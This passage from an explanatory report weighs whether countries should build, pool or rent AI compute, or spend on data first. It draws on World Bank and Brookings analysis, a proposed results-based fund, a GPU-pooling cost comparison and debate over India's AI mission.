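The World Bank's recommendations depend on the type of country. Large or technically advanced countries can build national machines with private partners and offer vouchers. Small countries with good networks can share regional centers or keep data abroad in a "data embassy", a site with the legal protection of an embassy. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2017. Countries without basic connectivity should put broadband first.

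Velasco and colleagues deal with the financing. They suggest public money and grants for basic infrastructure, and commercial loans only once a project has proven revenue. They studied nine global funds, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and drew up rules for a new one:

1. The country prepares an investment case that covers data and algorithms as well as compute.
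2. Independent experts review it, and no contributor to the fund holds more than 20% of the votes.
3. The fund pays for a first period, usually 12 months, and records a baseline.
4. It releases more money according to results.

They acknowledge that nobody has tested this on AI and that it rests on an analogy with health and climate funds. Still, the fourth step would have revealed India's problem early if results had been measured by GPUs in use rather than GPUs onboarded.

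### Build, pool, buy, or spend on data first

The strongest argument for building compute at home is control. In June 2026, a foreign government's order cut users off from two commercial models within hours, and some records can't legally leave the country. The World Bank also argues that private investors will build too little compute because it benefits universities and startups in ways its owner can't charge for. Developers, including Sarvam, have already trained several models on India's subsidised GPUs.

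The same World Bank report lists what a domestic data center needs to be viable: stable and affordable power, good connections, competitive costs, skilled staff and enough local demand. Few low-income countries have all of these. A country also lacks full control over its data center when the chips, replacement parts and export licences come from abroad.

Pooling GPUs with neighbours helps because countries rarely reach peak demand at the same time. Suppose five countries each want 256 GPUs for one ten-week training run a year and 40 for the other 42 weeks.

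| | Five separate clusters | One shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,280 | 500 |
| Purchase at $40,000 each | $51 million | $20 million |
| Occupancy | 32% | 82% |
| Cost per used hour | $5.37 | $2.10 |

At October's H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, the shared cluster is cheaper than renting, and the separate ones cost almost twice as much. But the saving depends on the countries taking turns. If all five want to train before the same election or budget deadline, four of them have to wait. Partners also have to agree on where the machine goes, how to split the cost and which country's law covers the data.

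Brookings offers South Africa's CHPC as a model for pooling demand across southern Africa. Neighbouring countries can get computing time there, but South Africa owns the machine, and partner countries have used only about 12% of the hours. The CHPC is therefore weak evidence on whether several governments can own and fund a cluster together. EuroHPC is better evidence, but its members are mostly rich and already shared a budget.

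**Buying access abroad.** A government that rents compute pays for the hours it uses, can start within weeks and has no chips to replace. The World Bank calls compute highly tradable across borders, and Velasco and colleagues write that not every country needs its own. For the country in the first table, renting 322,000 GPU-hours a year would cost about $880,000 at $2.74 an hour, while buying 53 GPUs would cost $2.1 million upfront.

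Renting compute leaves a budget exposed to exchange rates, shortages and foreign governments' decisions. The unused cloud credits also show that cheap access alone doesn't attract users.

Some argue that a national programme should spend on data and skills before compute. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that compute takes over 40% of the mission's budget, even though global competition makes it cheaper every year whether or not India pays, and a chip bought now is outdated within a few years. It adds that nobody else has the same reason to record India's languages. Subbarao told Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre, who heads the African Peer Review Mechanism, an African Union body, pointed to a more basic gap when she told the Cape Town conference that 57% of African schools have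 no computers.

Sahdev overstates how reliably compute gets cheaper for a buyer. The cost of reaching a given test score has fallen fast, but the price of renting an H100 rose in 2026. Preparing data also takes some compute, because a team can't tell whether its text is good without training a model on it. Velasco and colleagues point out that neglecting any one of data, algorithms and compute holds back the other two.

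His argument about proportions is stronger. One percent of the mission's budget, about $10.9 million, would pay more than 360 people $2,500 a month for a year to collect and check text. That would help a language like Wolof, which has 13 million tokens of usable raw text, far more than another thousand GPUs would.

The disagreement is partly about what a country lacks, which a ministry can find out cheaply before committing to a cluster. In the first year it can fund text, training and a block of rented compute hours with light paperwork, and record every request it refuses or delays. If approved users don't use all the hours, more chips won't help. If they do, and the log shows steady demand for at least two-thirds of the planned cluster, the ministry has a case for buying, and it can use its neighbours' logs to decide whether to buy jointly. India took on capacity first and is now looking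 for users abroad. Cassava started with a small site, filled it, and is now looking for money to build more.
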